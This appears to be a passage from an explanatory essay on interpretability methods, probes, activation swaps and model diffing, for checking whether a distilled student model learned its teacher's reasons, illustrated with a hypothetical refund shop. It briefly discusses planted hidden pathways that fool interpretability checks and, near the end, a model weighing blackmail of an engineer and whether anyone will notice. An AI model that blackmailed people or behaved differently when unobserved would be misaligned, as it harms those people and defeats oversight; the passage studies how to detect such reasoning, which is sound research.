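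The shop's old orders are unsuitable for training the probe because it might learn to detect "over 30 days" instead of "claim closed". The shop has to invent orders in which age and claim status vary independently, train the probe on some of them, and test it on the rest.

Good test cases can also change how a problem looks while keeping the rule. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) trained image classifiers to tell triangles that point up from triangles that point down. They then tested the classifiers on pentagons, made by cutting a vertical slice from the middle of each triangle. Some classifiers were trained with explanations that marked the part of the image that decides the answer. After training on 100 images, these got 85.5% of the pentagons right, compared with 67.3% for classifiers trained on labels alone. Even the classifiers trained with explanations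 hadn't fully learned the rule.

### Swapping one value between two orders

The student probably doesn't store "the supplier will pay" in a single unit. More likely it spreads the value over many activations that also hold other facts about the order. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe a method for separating such a value, called distributed alignment search. It learns a matrix W that rewrites the activations h so that a few coordinates hold the quantity and the others hold everything else. If D selects those few coordinates and I is the identity matrix, the new activations are

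ĥ = W⁻¹ [ (I − D) W h(target) + D W h(source) ]

The target is the run whose answer the researchers are testing, and the source supplies the new value. Suppose the target is a 20-day-old order with an open claim, which the student approves, and the source is the same order with a closed claim. After the swap, a student that relies on the supplier should refuse, and one that counts days should still approve. The shop can swap the order's age in the same way. It should also use a target that the student refuses, such as a 45-day-old order with a closed claim.

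The numbers in this table are invented. The first row gives the probe's accuracy, and the others give the share of decisions that change.

| Measurement | Supplier decides | Days decide | Refuses if either is bad | Refuses only if both are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the claim | 99% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Approved order, claim swapped to closed | 93% | 2% | 92% | 4% |
| Approved order, age swapped to 45 days | 3% | 95% | 91% | 5% |
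| Refused order, claim swapped to open | 92% | 3% | 4% | 90% |
| Refused order, age swapped to 20 days | 4% | 94% | 5% | 91% |
| Approved order, closed claim copied from the prompted original | 85% | 3% | 84% | 5% |

The probe does about equally well on all four students because the claim appears in the record, and a network that reads the record will usually encode it. The swaps distinguish the students only when their results are considered together, because a student that follows the supplier and one that refuses if either condition is bad react the same way to a closed claim. A student that uses different rules for different orders would give figures in between.

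Editing the records and asking for new decisions could also tell these rules apart with much less work, but the swap adds information about how the student decides. If a value taken from a note about a bankruptcy changes the decision on an order that mentions only a claim, the student has something closer to the reason than a list of words to look for. If the student trained with its prompt, the shop should run the swaps with and without it, because a learned reason might be active only when the prompt is present, as unwanted traits can be in inoculated models.

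### What the comparison models add

Testing the original model with the prompt shows whether the teacher used the supplier at all or only applied the 30-day limit. Testing it without the prompt shows what the model already did before training, so the shop doesn't credit training with that.

For the refund shop, the result of the comparison with a student trained on unscaffolded answers is predictable before anyone trains a model. The training data are ten thousand bare decisions, and a script that counted days would have produced the same ones. A student trained on the script's decisions would differ from the refund student only because of the random seed. Anything the refund student has learned about suppliers must therefore have come from the order records or pre-training, not from the deleted prompt. The comparison is more useful if the shop saves the teacher's full probabilities or written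 reasoning. The second student could then learn from a teacher whose prompt gives the 30-day limit but leaves out the supplier.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) made a related comparison in *IA2*, with solved examples as the scaffold. They put a few in a model's prompt, fine-tuned copies of the model on the same examples, and compared the prompted and fine-tuned models' activations as they answered. The activations were fairly similar in the first and last layers but differed in the middle ones. The researchers then trained student models to match the prompted model's activations as well as its responses.

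A model can learn to copy a prompted model's responses without copying its internal processing. With four examples of grade-school mathematics, Qwen3 4B scored 66.4% after imitating the prompted model's responses and 77.0% when it also matched the activations, compared with 76.4% for the prompted model itself. The scores for imitation alone had a standard deviation of 18 points between runs. A small Llama model scored 36.1% after imitating the teacher's full probabilities and 37.0% when it also matched the activations, though the gap was 11 points on movie reviews.

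### Information that a model carries but doesn't use

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself rather than by finding information the model represents. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check in which researchers assign random labels to words and train a second probe on them. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the first may have memorized the words. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers also remove the direction the probe found and check whether the model's behavior changes.

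Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether two-layer networks that close nested brackets use the information a probe can read from them. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but removing that information didn't reduce accuracy. When the researchers blocked the attention link from each closing bracket to its partner, accuracy on distant pairs fell by about 97 points. Blocking a random link lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Further tests suggested that depth information does help direct the network's attention, so removing information from one place can fail to show that the network uses it elsewhere.

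The same problem arises with more ordinary models and concepts. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found directions in Qwen3 14B that often showed which category a concept belonged to, but changing them had little effect on the words the model produced.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked them by how closely they matched the probe and separately by how strongly they affected the answer. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing sets of shared features changed 13% to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe used and 1% for random ones.

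The researchers had chosen the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so some gap was likely. When they chose features on half of the data and tested on the other half, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest. In one test of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way.

### Activations that never occur naturally

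Patching assumes that the altered network is in a state it could have reached by itself. Grant and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. Suppose a network's normal activations, reduced to two numbers, all lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. One run gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Copying the first number from the first run into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin, about 41% farther than any normal activation can be. This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate parts of the network that normal inputs never use.

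This problem is especially likely with the refund student, because none of its training orders was 20 days old with a closed claim. The shop can reduce the risk by running a real order of that kind through the student and checking that the swapped activations resemble the ones from that order.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the risk by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on the researchers' ordinary prompts but could respond when an intervention pushed activations into unusual states. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". The researchers ran distributed alignment search on the altered models. For the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect, 81% to 100% of the method's successes on this task relied mainly on the planted pathways. In those cases, a researcher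 would have seen the predicted answer and credited the wrong mechanism.

Checking how far the copied activations were from natural ones didn't help, because the misleading swaps tended to be closer on this task. Liu and Chen had more success when they limited activity in later layers to its normal range and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This check ranked a misleading swap above a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time when the pathway pushed single units out of range. It was much less reliable when only the combination of units was unusual.

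The results for unaltered models were more reassuring. When the researchers copied all of a token's activations at one layer, no success in any model showed the kind of unusual activity their check can detect. The suspicious cases came from Qwen2.5 7B when the researchers barred the search from the most likely directions. In one such test, on matching verbs to subjects, 49 of 154 successes looked suspicious. For the refund student, it would be safer to copy all the activations at the claim entry first and search for special directions afterward.

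Even a sound intervention can produce results that fit several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, and found that several circuits and several algorithms fit the same network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons also occur in pretrained language models. They were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting them to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs, also gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

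This matters less to the refund shop than to someone who wants to explain the whole network. If every circuit that fits the evidence passes through "the supplier will pay", the shop doesn't need to know which circuit is right.

### Patterns that also appear in the controls

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, applied this kind of caution to Coconut and CODI, which reason with vectors instead of written steps. Earlier researchers had found suggestive patterns in these vectors. On ProsQA, where the model follows links through a graph, Coconut seemed to use its vectors to explore several routes at once and gradually settle on the right one. On grade-school arithmetic, researchers could translate CODI's vectors into correct intermediate results, as though the model were using a scratchpad.

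Aswal and colleagues trained a control model through the same stages as Coconut but replaced its vectors with fixed tokens, so no result could be fed from one vector into the next. The control showed the same search pattern on the graphs, and on arithmetic its activations translated into correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. A second control, a Coconut model trained with its stages partly mixed, still had this feedback but showed the opposite search pattern. The patterns therefore can't be evidence for the mechanisms researchers had proposed.

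The researchers then removed the vectors or tokens at test time. These are the results for GPT-2 Small:

| Model | Graphs: with, without | Arithmetic: with, without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens, no feedback | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0%, 91.8% | 30.8%, 39.1% |

Coconut's vectors were essential for arithmetic but almost irrelevant for graphs, where they had looked most like a search. The mixed-stage model did better at arithmetic without its vectors. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a model that writes out its steps, so the mixed training may have preserved its ability to write out steps too.

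Next they ran the model on a different problem and copied in activations from the original one. The score for each patch was

recovery = 1 − KL(original ‖ patched) / KL(original ‖ unpatched)

A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the original output, and 0 means it had no effect. On graphs, copying the activations at the vectors restored almost nothing. On arithmetic, copying the activations at all the vectors together restored more than copying the prompt's activations did, for both Coconut models and CODI.

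In a finer test, Aswal and colleagues found the directions within each vector to which the loss was most sensitive. Removing these directions left graph accuracy intact, but amplifying them changed many of Coconut's answers, more than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that a model's use of its vectors is a matter of degree. But they amplified the directions by up to 100 times, which probably put the network in states it would never otherwise reach. The result shows that the vectors can influence the answer, but not that they normally do.

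On graphs, each Coconut vector was nearly a copy of the one before, while on arithmetic the vectors changed from step to step. This roughly matches the removal results, but a changing vector alone is no better evidence of influence than a readable one. The researchers mostly used GPT-2 Small, with some tests on a 1-billion-parameter Llama.

### Copying reasoning into a run without it

Copying activations from a scaffolded run into an unscaffolded one has a close precedent in research on written reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave two models each grade-school problem twice, once asking for steps and once asking for only the answer. They copied one layer's activations at one token of the written steps to the end of the answer-only prompt, and the model continued from there.

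Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written reasoning steps and 8.7% without them. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, including nearly all of those the model had got wrong with steps. The figure for Qwen2.5 7B was 99.7%. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that single activations often contain enough information to solve the problem, even when the written reasoning fails.

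Requiring only "at least one" successful patch is a lenient test, because the researchers tried every token in about half of the layers. For a 150-token trace in Llama's 32 layers, that would allow around 2,400 attempts. Single patches succeeded 18% to 33% of the time on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers replaced the activations in successful patches with random ones of the same size, 20.7% still led to the right answer.

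Another possible explanation is that many patches worked by canceling the instruction not to show steps, after which Llama solved the problem in the usual way. After a patch, Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full set of steps, but 10.8% of the time when it gave only an answer, little better than without a patch. Patches from verbs worked 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for patches from the numbers in a calculation, and patches from early in the trace worked better than later ones. Copying activations from the steps of a different problem would help to test this explanation.

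Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) included such a control in a much smaller study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, which used 32 word problems and the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They took the outputs of attention heads from a run with written steps and copied them into a run without steps, just after "The answer is". Copying single heads had little effect, but copying sets of heads moved the model's probabilities toward those it had with steps. Head outputs from another problem's steps had a weaker effect in the same direction, and random activations did not reproduce the effect. The copied activations seem to contain both problem-specific information and a general signal.

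The researchers also switched off the selected heads while the model wrote its steps, and accuracy fell from 65.6% to zero. Switching off randomly chosen heads reduced it to 37.5%. But switching off heads selected for their response to random activations reduced it to 12.5%, so some of the selected heads may simply be essential to the model. Switching off the selected heads also made the model worse at plain sums such as 14 + 312.

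Both studies compare two prompts for one model, so they don't test what a student learned in training. The refund shop could adapt the design by copying activations from the prompted teacher into the student, which is easiest when the student started as a copy of the same model. The activations would have to come from a point where the teacher has computed whether the supplier will pay but not yet whether to refuse the refund, because activations that already contain the refusal could make almost any student refuse. A failed copy wouldn't show that the student lacks the reason, because the student might use it in a different internal format.

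### Matching a teacher's parts to a student's

A student can also do the same computation in a different layer from its teacher. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a student with half as many layers. One task was to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The student got 87.3% right and the teacher 94.0%. An attention head in the teacher's layer 9 compares the years, and a head in the student's layer 4 had a similar attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945. Patching between layers with the same number would have missed this match.

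Faumi and Sumanathilaka say that distillation moved this mechanism. But DistilGPT-2 started with copies of every other layer of its teacher, and the matching heads have the same position within their layers, so the mechanism may have come from those copies.

The other task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the park. John gave a ball to". In 94.8% of cases, the teacher correctly preferred the name that appears only once, but the student did so in only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that the student may favor names it has seen more often, although they didn't test this. The student still wrote fluent text, so general measures of quality wouldn't have revealed the failure.

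In a small test in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama student on reasoning traces from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They ran both models on 128 of the teacher's traces and scored each sentence by how much attention it received from later sentences. The rank correlation between the two models' scores rose from 0.70 before training to 0.78 after it on mathematics problems, and from 0.67 to 0.71 on general exam questions. The overlap between the models' five highest-scoring sentences also increased, from roughly two and a half sentences to three in mathematics.

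Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's important sentences. But most of the agreement between student and teacher was there before training, and attention doesn't show that the student uses a sentence in the same way. They also didn't report results for a student trained on scrambled traces. Such a student might have come to agree with the teacher just by learning the teacher's style.

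Other methods compare a model before and after fine-tuning, without anyone having to specify what to look for first. The simplest subtracts the old activations from the new ones on the same text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that training on a narrow subject leaves recognizable signs of that subject in the difference. A crosscoder learns one set of features from both models and identifies those that only one model has. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to subtle changes, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends it to models with different designs, which would suit a student that isn't a copy of its teacher.

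*Delta-Crosscoder* cites a growing body of work in which fine-tuning mostly adjusted mechanisms that a model already had. This fits the conjecture that context distillation mainly activates mechanisms the student already has, though one of those could be a shortcut. For the refund student, these methods could suggest quantities that the shop hadn't thought of, such as the tone of the customer's message, which the shop could test with swaps.

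### Larger models and moral reasons

Most of this evidence comes from models with 100 million to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Anthropic's experiment that replaced Texas with California used a commercial Claude model, so size isn't an absolute barrier. But that experiment traced a single factual lookup and didn't test what remained after training with a scaffold. Outside researchers can't patch a model whose weights a company keeps private, so the companies would have to run such tests themselves or give others access. A natural comparison would be between the version of Claude Sonnet 4 trained on plain refusals and the version trained on refusals with more ethical discussion.

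The first step would be the hardest. The refund rule depends on whether a supplier will pay, which the shop can look up. But if a model declines to blackmail an engineer, the relevant quantity might be the harm to the engineer, the lack of consent, the deception or the loss of human control. People disagree about what counts as harm, so the labels used to train a probe would depend on the researchers' judgment. The probe might also learn to detect threatening language or a dramatic plot.

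Researchers could still build cases that separate some of these. In one case, a friendly, unremarkable email would do the engineer the same harm as the threat. In another, the message reads like blackmail, but the engineer has asked for it for a security drill. If the model responds to harm, swapping the internal value for harm between such cases should change its decision. Whether anyone will notice is easier to define and would be a good place to start, because researchers can change whether a log exists while keeping everything else the same.

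A moral decision can also have several sufficient reasons. A model that cares about both harm and deception should still refuse when a swap removes only the harm. Its unchanged answer would look like evidence that it had ignored the harm. Researchers would have to swap the values separately and together, as with the refund student that refuses if either condition is bad. A probe for harm would describe only that value, in isolation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, makes the same general point about single features and recommends studying circuits as well.
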